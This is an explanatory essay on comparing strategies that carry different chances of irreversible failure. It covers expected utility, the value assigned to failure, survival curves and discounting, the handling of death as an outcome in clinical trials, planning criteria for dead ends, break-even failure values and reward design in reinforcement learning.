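# Comparing strategies that differ in their chance of irreversible failure

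## Expected payoffs and failures that cannot be undone

Decision theory, the study of how to choose well, usually compares uncertain options by scalar evaluation. This method gives each option a single number, normally an average of the values of its possible results, and ranks the options by that number. The average requires a value for every possible result, including irreversible failure, an event after which the process under evaluation cannot resume. When a firm goes bankrupt or a species dies out, for example, the earnings or history that would have followed never happen. Theorists disagree about how to assign a value to such an event, and about whether a sound comparison needs one.

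### Strategies, payoffs and utility

A strategy is a plan with a move for every situation that might come up. "Hold the shares until they lose a fifth of their price, then sell" is a strategy, while "hold the shares today" is a single move. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for whoever receives it. A strategy's payoff usually depends partly on chance, so theorists work with the expected payoff, which is the sum of all the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

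The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the sum with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order stays the same, but leaving the umbrella yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it. The better choice changes because an expected payoff depends on the distances between the values of the results as well as on their order.

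Money is a poor measure of those distances. Buchak's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a gambler with one dollar left. An even chance of two dollars or nothing has the same average payoff as keeping the dollar, yet nobody should take the bet if losing means going without food. Theorists therefore average utility, a number for how much a person prefers each result to the others. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive these numbers from a person's choices between lotteries, provided the choices obey certain axioms.

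The holiday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the method. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This person chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, at various odds. If the person is indifferent when the lottery has a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok therefore gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. Both scales represent the same preferences and lead to the same choices, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures.

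A utility scale thus has no natural zero or unit. Buchak concludes that the zero point is not a real fact about anyone's values. This matters when a strategy can fail, because assigning failure a utility of 0 places it a definite distance below the other results, although the analyst may think of the 0 as leaving the entry blank.

### Failure over time

Models of irreversible failure usually represent it as an absorbing state, which is a state that a process never leaves once it enters. In each period, the process is in one of several states and has given chances of moving to another. For example, a firm might have high reserves, low reserves or none. It can move back and forth between high and low reserves, but if having none means permanent bankruptcy, that state is absorbing.

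Engineers have long practice with failures of this kind. In NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, the section on basic terms separates repairable systems from populations in which a failed unit is gone for good. Two descriptions go with the second kind. The survival curve gives, for each future date, the probability that a unit has not yet failed. The hazard rate gives the chance of failing in the next period for units that have lasted so far. (NIST defines it for an instant, like the reading on a speedometer; for yearly decisions a yearly chance will do.)

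In one of NIST's examples, a car fuel pump runs 800 hours a year. About 30% of these pumps fail within five years, so the survival curve is at about 0.70 after year five. The same model implies a rising hazard rate. Roughly 3% of new pumps fail in their first year, but nearly 10% of the pumps that reach the start of the fifth year fail during that year.

Even a constant hazard of 1% a year lowers the probability of survival to about 0.90 after ten years and 0.37 after a hundred. These figures don't measure how bad failure is. The engineer and the customer must first agree on what counts as a failure, and NIST then applies the same methods to a fault that kills people as to a machine setting that has drifted.

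Payoffs that arrive at different times need discounting before they can be added up. The present value of a later payoff is the payoff divided by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance British officials used in February 2026, gives a rate of 3.5% for the first thirty years, so a benefit of £100 in ten years counts as £70.89 today. Half a percentage point of that rate is for impatience, and two points are for growth, on the grounds that people who expect to be richer will get less out of an extra pound. The remaining point is for "catastrophic risk", an allowance for unpredictable disruptions that appraisals normally leave out.

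Suppose an analyst discounts future payoffs by 1% a year because they may never arrive. The analyst is in effect multiplying each payoff by a survival curve, and so implicitly assigns a value of zero to every case in which the payoff never arrives.

An allowance for disaster can also lower the discount rate. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended that the Treasury lower the standard rate to 3%, and their estimate of its risk-free part includes a disaster term that reduces it by half a percentage point. They reason that an investment made now is especially valuable if society later becomes much poorer. This reasoning applies to a slump that society survives, but not to an event that leaves nobody to receive the benefit.

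### Two options and a missing number

Suppose option A survives with probability 0.99 and then yields 60, while option B survives with probability 0.90 and then yields 100. The 60 and 100 are surviving payoffs, meaning each option's expected payoff given that failure does not occur. Each is the total discounted utility of everything that follows survival. Failure can occur only once, before any payoff, so each option's survival curve reduces to a single probability.

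We cannot yet tell which strategy has the higher expected payoff. A yields 60 in 99 cases out of 100, but its expected payoff also depends on the value assigned to the hundredth case, in which it fails. We call this number the failure value, F, and it covers everything from the moment of failure on.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of survival | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Surviving payoff | 60 | 100 |
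| Expected payoff | 59.4 + 0.01F | 90 + 0.10F |
| Expected payoff if F = 0 | 59.4 | 90 |
| Expected payoff if F = −1,000 | 49.4 | −10 |

Option B has a much higher expected payoff than A if failure is valued at zero, but A has the higher expected payoff if failure is valued at −1,000. The break-even failure value, at which the two options have equal expected payoffs, is somewhere in between.

A rule that assigns a payoff to failure, such as "zero after death", is a completion. Because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, this completion gives no stable advice. Suppose the analyst adds 1,000 to the surviving payoffs of 60 and 100, which preserves their order and the distance between them, but keeps failure at zero. A is now worth 0.99 × 1,060 = 1,049.4 and B is worth 0.90 × 1,100 = 990, so A now ranks above B. If the analyst had also added 1,000 to the failure value, both totals would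 have risen by exactly 1,000 and B would still be ahead. The completion is therefore meaningful only once the analyst has decided how far below 60 a failure lies.

The difficulty comes entirely from the unequal survival chances. If both options survived with probability 0.95, A would be worth 57 + 0.05F and B would be worth 95 + 0.05F. B leads by 38 whatever F may be. In general the expected payoff of A minus that of B is

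p_A × a − p_B × b + (p_B − p_A) × F,

where p_A and p_B are the survival probabilities and a and b the surviving payoffs. The failure value carries a weight equal to the gap in survival, and when the gap closes it drops out.

This cancellation relies on Independence, one of the axioms of expected utility. Under this axiom, if two options give some outcome the same probability, a person's opinion of that outcome should not affect the choice between them. People do not always choose this way. The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known exception in the 1950s. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But when a 66% chance of nothing replaces the 66% chance of $2,400 in both options, many people switch to the gamble. Whether that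 is a mistake is still disputed. Anyone who accepts Independence, though, can compare options that are equally likely to fail without assigning a value to failure.

### Where the failure value comes from

In a February 2026 paper on games with irreversible failure, Kirk argued that any value assigned to failure comes from outside the model. A game's description lists the players, their possible moves, the probabilities, and the payoffs while play continues. An absorbing failure ends play, so the description contains no later payoffs to average, and an analyst who computes an expected payoff has to add them. Two analysts who agree on every probability and payoff in the game can therefore value failure differently and rank the strategies in opposite orders, as happens with A and B when one analyst values failure at 0 and the other at −1,000. Kirk considers this a fault in how the theory represents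 the problem, regardless of the players' preferences, and offers theorems meant to show that a sound evaluation must compare survival first and payoffs second.

Decision theory has a standard answer, much older than Kirk's paper, which treats failure as one more outcome and assigns its utility in the same way as Bangkok's. Suppose someone is indifferent between a certain 60 and a lottery with a 95% chance of 100 and a 5% chance of failure. The lottery must then also be worth 60, so failure must be worth −700. This doesn't require imagining payoffs after the end, because utility in this sense represents what the chooser prefers now, and a living person can prefer a 1% risk of death to a 10% risk. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory is the classic statement for choices without given odds, and in Buchak's account he took an outcome to include everything the agent cares about. On this view, F belongs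 in the problem as much as the 60 and the 100, which also express somebody's preferences.

The answer assumes that some finite number will fit. This assumption comes from another axiom, Continuity, which implies that, however bad an outcome is, a person would accept a small enough chance of it for a marginal gain. Many people reject this when asked directly, saying that no chance of death, however small, would be worth $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, and crossing a street carries a tiny chance of being killed.

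Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, sets out the same exchange and does not think the example of crossing the street settles it. The fact that people take such risks does not show that refusing them would be irrational, and people may not even think of the danger when they cross. The doubt is easier to feel when the stakes are larger. Many people would say that a social planner who is already certain of a fantastic outcome should not accept any chance of human extinction, however small, to add one minute of happy life for one person. Someone who holds that view cannot give a finite value for F.

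Neither Kirk nor the standard theorists, however, can treat zero as a neutral payoff for failure, and both use ordinary expected utility to compare strategies with equal chances of survival. Some irreversible failures also have a payoff in the model. In Kirk's own example of a bank run, a depositor who comes too late still collects a liquidation payment, which the model includes. The two sides disagree about cases where the model has no payoff for failure. Kirk holds that the evaluation should then do without one, while the standard theorist would determine it from the chooser's preferences, which the model was supposed to represent.

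One way to choose between A and B is to estimate the value of failure and compare expected payoffs. Subtracting a penalty for failure from an otherwise ordinary expected payoff is equivalent. If the break-even value is known, it may be enough to judge whether the value of failure is above or below it. Someone who thinks no finite value will do can treat failure as infinitely bad. The survival-first rule assigns no value to failure. It ranks options by their probability of survival and uses payoffs only to break ties, so it selects A. Another method is to cap the probability of failure and choose the option with the best payoff within that limit. A 5% cap allows only A, while a 15% cap allows both and leads to B.

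## Describing each option by its survival odds and its payoffs

The survival probabilities and payoffs for options A and B were given. In a real decision, someone has to produce those numbers, and a careless description can determine the ranking before anyone has discussed the value of failure. Describing the options takes four steps: deciding what counts as failure, setting a time horizon, writing each option's survival curve, and writing its payoffs.

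### The four steps

The first step is to check that the failure is final. Planning theory, the branch of computer science concerned with reaching a goal when actions have uncertain results, has a strict test for this. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) defines a dead end as a state from which no strategy has any chance of reaching the goal. Whether a state is a dead end therefore depends on the goal and the moves available. A firm without reserves is at a dead end if nobody will lend to it, but not if its owner can put in fresh money.

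Failure can also be final for one purpose but not for another. The *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually known as E9(R1), comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common rules for trials. It lists the loss of a leg, along with death, as a terminal event in trials that measure the symptoms of foot ulcers. A patient who loses the leg is still alive but no longer has the ulcer whose symptoms the trial was measuring.

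A missing measurement is different from a value that does not exist. A patient who misses an appointment still has a blood pressure, whereas a dead patient has none. In *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, a list of questions from an industry working group, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025) asked ICH to distinguish the two cases more clearly. Some trial teams had argued that a mishandled laboratory sample falls under the same definition as a death.

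The check matters because even a small chance of recovery can be enough to calculate the missing failure value without a number from outside the model. Suppose a closed firm earns nothing but has a 1% chance each year of reopening. If the yearly discount rate is r and the yearly chance of reopening is q, the closed firm is worth q/(r + q) times as much as one that has just reopened. At a discount rate of 3.5%, that is 0.01/0.045, or about 22%.

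The horizon is the last date the comparison covers. There should be a reason for choosing it, such as the end of a lease. The payoffs should include a closing value for whatever a survivor still has ahead on that date. Without that value, a firm thriving on the last day scores the same as one about to close.

If the hazard is constant, an analyst can build the whole survival curve from one number, because half of a group will have failed after roughly 0.69 divided by the hazard. Ortholand, Lee and Bind (2026), in *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death*, used this relation to convert a median survival of 18 to 22 months into a monthly hazard between 0.032 and 0.038 when they simulated trials of a fatal disease. This method doesn't work for anything that wears out, like the fuel pumps in NIST's example.

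The whole survival curve matters, not only its last point. Two plans may both have a 0.90 chance of lasting ten years, though one has all its risk in the first week and the other in the last week. Over the decade, a firm on the early-risk plan stays open for nine years on average, and a firm on the late-risk plan for almost ten. Medical statisticians call this average the restricted mean survival time, and it equals the area under the survival curve up to the chosen date.

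The last part of the description lists the payoff at each date for as long as the process runs. The entries after failure are left unspecified. Ortholand and colleagues write an asterisk there to show that the outcome after death is not a real number and cannot be ranked against real numbers.

This example compares two plans for a firm with a three-year horizon. To keep the arithmetic short, there is no discounting or closing value, and the firm collects each year's profit only if it is still open at year-end.

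| | Cautious plan | Bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate per year | 1% | 5% |
| Probability of being open after year 1 | 0.990 | 0.950 |
| after year 2 | 0.980 | 0.903 |
| after year 3 | 0.970 | 0.857 |
| Profit per year while open | 20 | 30 |
| Surviving payoff | 60 | 90 |
| Expected profit before any failure | 58.8 | 81.3 |
| Weight on the failure value F | 0.030 | 0.143 |

The expected profit is the sum of each year's profit multiplied by the survival curve's value for that year. Multiplying a surviving firm's total profit by the final survival probability gives only 0.857 × 90 = 77.2 for the bold plan, because it leaves out the 4.1 contributed by firms that earn money for a year or two and then close. Options A and B had no such earnings because their failures came before any payoff.

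### A hazard that never ends

A strategy's expected payoff given survival has to be stated for a chosen horizon, because the expected payoff given eternal survival is undefined when the annual hazard h is constant and above zero. The probability of lasting t years is (1 − h)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. At 1% a year, about one process in 23,000 lasts a thousand years, and the probability of lasting for ever is exactly zero. Computing the expected payoff given eternal survival would therefore mean dividing zero by zero.

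Comparing the chances of surviving forever doesn't help either. That chance is zero whether a strategy's hazard is 1% or 50%, so a survival-first rule with an infinite horizon would rank the two as equally safe.

An option has a nonzero chance of surviving forever only if its hazard falls fast enough that the yearly hazards sum to a finite total. If the hazard starts at 1% and halves every year, the total is 2% and the chance of never failing is about 98%. But if the hazard is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the total grows without limit and failure is eventually certain, although it may take an immense time.

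The expected payoff over an endless future can still be finite, because a constant hazard acts on later payoffs as extra discounting. A payoff v due in t years arrives with probability (1 − h)^t, so at a discount rate of r its expected present value is

v × ((1 − h)/(1 + r))^t,

which is what an analyst would get by ignoring the hazard and discounting at a yearly rate of (1 + r)/(1 − h) − 1. For small rates this is close to r + h. With r at 2.5% and h at 1%, it comes to 3.54%.

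That is nearly the Treasury's standard rate of 3.5%, which already includes one percentage point for catastrophic risk. An analyst who discounts at the standard rate and also multiplies by a survival curve may be counting the same risk twice. The Treasury uses the same allowance for every project, but the hazard here depends on the strategy, so strategies with different hazards need different rates.

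Now let a strategy pay v at the end of every year it survives, and let F be the value of failure, counted at the end of the year in which it happens. Adding up all the years gives

expected payoff = ((1 − h)v + hF)/(r + h).

If failure is valued at zero and r is still 2.5%, a payoff of 1 a year is worth 28.3 at a hazard of 1% and 21.8 at a hazard of 2%. The riskier strategy would need a yearly payoff about 30% higher to match the safer one. The value of failure, F, is weighted by h/(r + h), which is 0.29 at the lower hazard and 0.44 at the higher. Both strategies are certain to fail eventually, but F still affects the comparison because the riskier one tends to fail sooner, so F is discounted less. The two weights would be equal only if the discount rate were zero.

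### Comparing survivors only

Comparing one option's survivors with the other's, which is the easiest comparison when only survivors have payoffs, can make the better option look worse. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients survive a year on an old treatment, with a quality of life of 0.8 on a scale where 1 is full health. A new treatment leaves those 80 unchanged and also saves the other 20, who are frail and have a quality of life of 0.3. The average quality of life among survivors is then 0.7 with the new treatment, compared with 0.8 with the old one, even though the new treatment saves 20 more people and makes nobody worse off.

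If life at 0.3 is better than death, the new treatment leaves no patient worse off. But the average score among survivors falls from 0.80 to 0.70, because the treatment adds 20 survivors who score 0.3. If death counts as 0, the average over all 100 patients rises from 0.64 to 0.70.

The zero for death is an added assumption, like the zero for A and B, but the comparison depends on it less than one might expect. If death has the value D on this scale, the old treatment averages 0.64 + 0.2D, so the new one has a higher average whenever D is below 0.3, which is the quality of life of the patients it saves.

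ICH advises against relying on the average among survivors. If a treatment saves lives, its effect on survivors may still be of interest, but ICH considers the outcome to be survival together with whatever the trial measures. The mistake is harder to spot when the survival rates are equal than it is in the example. A treatment that saves ten frail patients and kills ten robust ones leaves the number of survivors unchanged but lowers their average.

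A trial in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that gradually takes away control of movement, has the same weakness. The trial tested the drug olesoxime on 512 people. Its analysts found no effect on survival, but they reported better physical function at nine months, though not at eighteen. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but Ortholand and colleagues object that the estimate came only from patients who were still alive, and the deaths may have made the groups differ.

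### Outcomes truncated by death

Statisticians say that death truncates an outcome when it ends both the outcome and the recording of it. ICH writes, "Measurements after a subject dies do not exist." E9(R1) therefore asks trial planners to define the estimand, a precise statement of the effect they want to estimate, and to decide in advance how that definition deals with death.

E9(R1) describes five strategies for events that interrupt a trial. One is to use the measurements taken after the event, which works when a patient changes drugs but not when a patient dies. Another is to imagine that the event had not happened. Ortholand and colleagues argue that, for death, this assumes the death could be prevented without changing the course of the illness. That is hard to believe in ALS and most chronic diseases, because the same biological process causes both the decline and the death. The other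 three strategies give different results in the example of the 100 patients.

| Comparison | Old treatment | New treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors only | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Composite, with death at 0 | 0.64 | 0.70 | +0.06 |
| Average while alive | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Patients who survive either way | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

A composite outcome counts death as one of the possible results. ICH calls death perhaps the clearest case for using one. This approach includes every patient, but it requires a decision about how to score or rank death. Statisticians who don't want to give death a number often rank it below every living state, then compute the probability that a patient does better on the new treatment, counting ties as half. In the example, 20 patients do better and 80 are tied, which gives 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60. The result would be the same if the frail patients' lives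 were scored 0.01 instead of 0.3, so ranking removes the need to put a value on death but ignores the size of the gain.

Even the ranking of outcomes is a substantial assumption. Ortholand and colleagues point out that a patient with a chronic and fatal disease may reasonably prefer a shorter life in better condition to a longer one with severe disability. They would let each patient decide how to rank the two.

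The while-alive approach averages each patient's outcomes up to death. The table assumes that under the old treatment the frail patients have an outcome of 0.3 until they die during the year. Their average is then 0.3 under both treatments, so the extra months they live do not affect it.

The approach can also find an effect where none exists. If everyone's quality of life is 0.8 in the first year of an illness and 0.4 in the second, a treatment that keeps a patient alive for the second year lowers that patient's average from 0.8 to 0.6, without making either year worse. The usual while-alive difference compares different stretches of time, so Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, deny that it measures the effect of a treatment on quality of life. The difficulty doesn't arise for a drug that relieves symptoms without changing the date of death, and ICH gives the relief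 of symptoms before death as a suitable use of the approach.

The principal-stratum approach is limited to patients who would survive under either treatment. The average difference between their outcomes under the two treatments is called the survivor average causal effect. Every patient in this group would have an outcome under both treatments, so the comparison doesn't require giving death a value or a rank. In the example, this group is the 80 robust patients. The effect is zero, which is correct for them but leaves out the 20 lives saved.

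Analysts have to infer who belongs to the group, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. They commonly assume that the new treatment never kills anyone whom the old one would have kept alive, and they also need assumptions about how measured traits, such as age or disease severity, relate to survival and to the outcome. Zhao and colleagues raise the ethical concern that a doctor who follows the result may give a useless or harmful treatment to somebody outside the group, which is usually healthier than the average patient.

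The group of patients who would survive on either drug also depends on when survival is measured. A patient who would survive three months on either drug might die within a year on at least one of them. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) raises the same concern about long trials, where the population behind the estimate may change.

Zhao and colleagues' reanalysis of a prostate cancer trial shows how much the choice matters in practice. The trial compared two chemotherapies in 487 men, and the newer combination had better survival but more severe side effects. Quality of life was scored from 0 to 100, with 5 points as the customary threshold for a difference that matters to patients. At each man's last measurement while alive, quality of life was 0.9 points higher on the newer combination. Among men who would have survived a year on either treatment, it was 6.0 points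 higher. Among those who would have survived three months on either, the estimate favoured the older treatment. The same data therefore gave one estimate well below the threshold and another above it, although all the confidence intervals included zero, so the trial does not show which treatment gave the better quality of life.

Zhao and colleagues propose splitting each patient's time in two. They compare outcomes directly over the period when the patient would be alive on either treatment. They then describe what the extra time added by one treatment is like, since there is nothing to compare it with. In the prostate trial, the last measurement in the shared period favoured the newer combination by 4.3 points. The extra time in the first year was about 0.05 years, or 18 days. They estimated some loss of quality during those days compared with the start of the trial, but the interval was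 wide enough to include an improvement.

This split can apply to all patients, not only to a healthy subgroup, and it separates length of life from quality of life. It still relies on knowing how long each patient would have lived on the treatment they did not receive, so it requires assumptions that no trial can fully test.

Ortholand and colleagues recommend a simpler pair of measures, the survivor average causal effect for function and the difference in restricted mean survival time for survival. In their simulations of a treatment that improves function but shortens life, the survivor effect alone showed only the benefit. The ranking-based probability was favourable to the treatment at early dates, when few patients had died, but unfavourable later, so the conclusion depended on the time horizon. The two recommended measures together showed both the benefit and the harm throughout.

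In the olesoxime data, the same methods gave evidence of different strength. At twelve months, the ranking-based probability had a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.60, above the 0.50 that would mean no effect. The interval for the survivor effect was −0.04 to 1.78 points of function, which just included zero. The ranking-based result was clearer partly because death was ranked as the worst outcome.

ICH's advice on reporting also lets readers see survival and payoff separately. A while-alive estimate should usually come with the distribution of times to death under each treatment, and a principal-stratum estimate with the share of patients in the stratum, where that is available. E9(R1) does not recommend one approach for every trial, and practice remains unsettled. After more than five years of experience with E9(R1), Fletcher and colleagues asked whether a trial's plan must always mention death,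 or only when deaths are likely. They also asked for clearer language on events after which outcomes do not exist, and reported strong, often opposing views on this within trial teams and in talks with regulators.

### Should the costs of failed runs count?

Planners face a version of the survivors-only problem when no policy is sure to reach the goal. They may want the policy with the lowest cost among those with the highest chance of success. This is a survival-first rule with costs in place of payoffs. Planners still have to decide whether to average the cost over all runs or only the successful ones.

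Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed averaging costs over successful runs only, and called the resulting problems stochastic safest and shortest path problems, or S3P. In one of his examples, two policies reach the goal with probability 0.95, and their average costs over all runs are 1.1 and 2.1. A third policy begins with a move that has a cost of −1 but leads to a dead end with probability 0.9, and the policy succeeds with probability 0.05. Its average cost is −0.9, so an agent that minimises expected cost will choose it and nearly always fail. An agent using the S3P criterion rejects it because of its low chance of success. The agent then compares the average costs of the other two over successful runs, which are about 1.05 (1/0.95) and 2.05 (1.95/0.95), and chooses the policy with the lower average.

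He also leaves out failed runs because their costs may never stop. If the dead end adds a cost of 1 at every step, every policy that can end up there has an infinite expected cost, so we can't use expected cost to tell which of these policies is better. Discounting makes the total finite but can favor the wrong policy. For example, if each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. A certain route to the goal with an immediate cost of 12 then looks worse than never reaching it.

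These arguments do not quite establish that failed runs should be assigned zero cost. Ranking policies first by their chance of success already rules out the policy that earns money by failing. And one can avoid an infinite total cost by no longer adding costs once a run reaches the dead end, while still counting what the agent spent on the way there.

*Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2017) takes this other course. Its criterion, minimum cost given maximum probability (MCMP), also starts with the policies that have the highest chance of success, but then minimises the expected cost over all runs, including those that reach dead ends. Teichteil-Königsbuch had earlier proposed the S3P criterion. MCMP is also quicker to compute, running up to ten times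 faster than earlier methods in the paper's experiments.

The two criteria can rank policies differently. Suppose two policies each succeed one time in three, the best chance available, and have these average costs.

| Average cost | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only (S3P) | 16/3 | 4 |
| All runs (MCMP) | 10/3 | 4 |

S3P selects the second policy and MCMP selects the first. The two averages imply that a failed run has a cost of 7/3 under the first policy and 4 under the second. Because two runs in three fail, the first policy's lower cost on failed runs outweighs its higher cost on successful ones.

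For choosing between policies, the case for MCMP is stronger whenever the costs are real, because fuel burned on a failed trip is still gone. S3P averages cost only over successful runs, so a policy could waste a thousand units on every failed run and score the same as one that wasted none. That average gives the expected cost of a success, which may be exactly what someone who pays only for successes needs.

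Counting the costs of failed runs does not require a value for failure, because those costs arise before the dead end and the model already contains them, like the 4.1 of profit from firms that later closed. What follows the dead end still has no assigned value. But both policies fail two times in three, so any single value for it adds the same amount to both totals, and the first policy stays ahead by 2/3.

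## Testing whether the value placed on failure decides the ranking

An analyst can ignore the value placed on failure, F, when two options are equally likely to fail. When the chances differ, the analyst may still not need an exact value. If option A is worth 59.4 + 0.01F and option B is worth 90 + 0.10F, lowering F by one point reduces B's value ten times as much as A's. The two options are equal at one value of F, so the analyst only needs to know whether failure is better or worse than that.

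### The break-even failure value

To find the meeting point, set the two expected payoffs equal:

p_A × a + (1 − p_A) × F = p_B × b + (1 − p_B) × F.

Solving for F gives the break-even failure value, z*:

z* = (p_A × a − p_B × b) / (p_A − p_B).

A and B have the same expected payoff, 56, when failure is worth (59.4 − 90)/0.09 = −340. B has the higher expected payoff if failure is worth more than that, and A does if it is worth less.

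The next step is to ask whether anyone could reasonably value failure on the other side of that number. Suppose the owners of a firm disagree about whether bankruptcy is worth −50 or −200. They don't need to resolve this, because B is ahead at both values. But if one of them can defend −700, the disagreement affects the choice, and they need a better estimate.

The break-even value of −340 means little on its own, because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. It is 400 points below A's payoff on survival, which is 60, while B's payoff on survival, 100, is 40 points above A's. A is therefore the better choice if the distance from 60 down to failure is more than ten times the distance from 60 up to 100. The break-even ratio of ten equals p_B/(p_A − p_B), so it depends only on the survival probabilities and is the same on every utility scale. It also means that someone who values failure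 at −340 would be indifferent between a certain 60 and a gamble with a 1 in 11 chance of failure and a 10 in 11 chance of 100.

Some comparisons need hardly any judgement about the value of failure. If surviving had a payoff of 100 under A and 60 under B, A would have both the lower risk of failure and the higher payoff. The break-even value would be (99 − 54)/0.09 = 500, so B would lead only if failure were valued at more than 500, five times the payoff from surviving under A.

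The break-even value is sensitive to the survival probabilities because calculating it involves dividing by the difference between them. If B survives with probability 0.95 instead of 0.90, the break-even value drops to −890. If B survives with probability 0.85, it rises to about −183. An analyst who knows only that B's survival probability is between 0.85 and 0.95 should check whether the defensible failure values lie outside the range from −890 to −183. The owners' value of −50 is outside this range but their −200 is within it, so they would have to resume their argument or find out more about B's risks.

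For strategies that earn something before they fail, the break-even calculation uses the expected payoff before failure instead of p × a, and the difference between the weights on F instead of the survival gap. The cautious and bold plans for a three-year firm were worth 58.8 + 0.030F and 81.3 + 0.143F, which are equal when F is about −199.

The formula assumes that both options fail in the same way. If A's failure is an orderly closure and B's leaves large debts, each failure needs its own value, and A leads when 59.4 + 0.01F_A is greater than 90 + 0.10F_B. If A's failure is valued at 0, A leads only when B's is valued below −306. Lowering the value of A's failure to −1,000 moves that threshold by only 100 points, to −406, because A fails so rarely.

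### Three or more options

Suppose there is also an option C, which survives with probability 0.96 and then yields 80.

| Option | Probability of survival | Surviving payoff | Expected payoff | Has the highest expected payoff when F is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 60 | 59.4 + 0.01F | below −580 |
| C | 0.96 | 80 | 76.8 + 0.04F | between −580 and −220 |
| B | 0.90 | 100 | 90 + 0.10F | above −220 |

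On a graph with F along the horizontal axis, each option is a straight line whose slope is its probability of failure. The best option at any F is the one with the highest line there. As failure gets worse, the highest line can only be replaced by a flatter one, so any change in the best option is to a safer one.

The old break-even value of −340 no longer matters, because at that value C is worth 63.2 and A and B are each worth 56. If the defensible failure values run from −500 to −250, the analyst can choose C without further work. If they run from −500 to −100, the choice is between B and C.

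Some options are never the best, whatever value is placed on failure. An option D that survives with probability 0.98 and yields 62 is safer than C and yields more than A. But it beats A only if failure is worth more than −136, and it beats C only if failure is worth less than −802. No value meets both conditions, so someone who ranks by expected payoff can discard D without settling what failure is worth.

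### A robot or a person

The test also works with costs instead of payoffs. The unknown is then the penalty for failure, which is the failure value with its sign reversed. Suppose a factory can give a task to a robot, which succeeds with probability 0.90 and costs $100, or to a person, who succeeds with probability 0.95 and costs $500.

If the factory pays for every attempt, the person costs $400 more than the robot and lowers the probability of failure by 0.05, so the break-even penalty is $400/0.05 = $8,000. If the factory pays only for successful attempts, the expected costs are $90 for the robot and $475 for the person, so the break-even penalty is $385/0.05 = $7,700. The payment rule therefore affects the choice only when a failure costs between $7,700 and $8,000.

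A manager can use the robot if a failure ruins a $1,000 part, but should use the person if a failure would wreck a $50,000 machine. Neither decision requires a precise estimate of the damage. The MCMP criterion from planning theory, which maximises the chance of success first and minimises cost second, selects the person in both cases. With the $1,000 part and payment for every attempt, that choice costs an average of $350 more per task, even after counting the parts it saves.

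### The shift check

Analysts sometimes assign failure a value without realizing it. If they add up payoffs in a spreadsheet that has no entries after failure, they are in effect valuing failure at 0. To test whether this affects the ranking, one can add the same constant to every surviving payoff, keep failure at 0, and recompute the ranking.

Adding 1,000 to the surviving payoffs of A and B, as in the earlier example, puts A ahead. The break-even value rises from −340 to 660 while failure stays at 0, so failure is now below the break-even value instead of above it. Adding any constant greater than 340, the distance between failure's default value of 0 and the original break-even value, also reverses the ranking.

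Expected-utility theorists reply that this misuses the scale. Moving the zero point changes the score of every outcome, including failure, by the same amount, so B stays ahead. Raising only the surviving payoffs describes a person with different preferences, for whom failure is 1,000 points worse relative to survival. On this account, the averaging is sound, and the mistake is scoring failure as zero without deliberately choosing that value.

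The reply is correct about the arithmetic, but the analyst still has to find the right value for failure. It also explains why a reversal is sometimes harmless. For an investor who cares only about dollars, the zero is defensible, because a closed firm pays exactly $0 and adding $1,000 to the profits of open firms would change the facts of the case. Changing the unit from dollars to cents doesn't test the value placed on failure, because zero stays zero.

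When payoffs arrive every year, a positive constant added to each one accumulates for as long as the process survives, so it favors the plan that survives longer on average. Adding c to each year's profit adds 2.94c to the cautious plan's expected total and 2.71c to the bold plan's, because those are the average numbers of years for which they collect a profit. The bold plan's lead disappears once c reaches about 98.

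### Death and the range of rewards

This effect is important in reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward after each step. The agent learns a policy, or strategy, that earns a large total reward. In Q-learning, a standard method, the estimated value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on training agents to drive, gives the formula for runs that end at a collision. It multiplies the value of the next action by 1 − c, where c is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The estimate therefore includes every reward up to the first collision and nothing after it.

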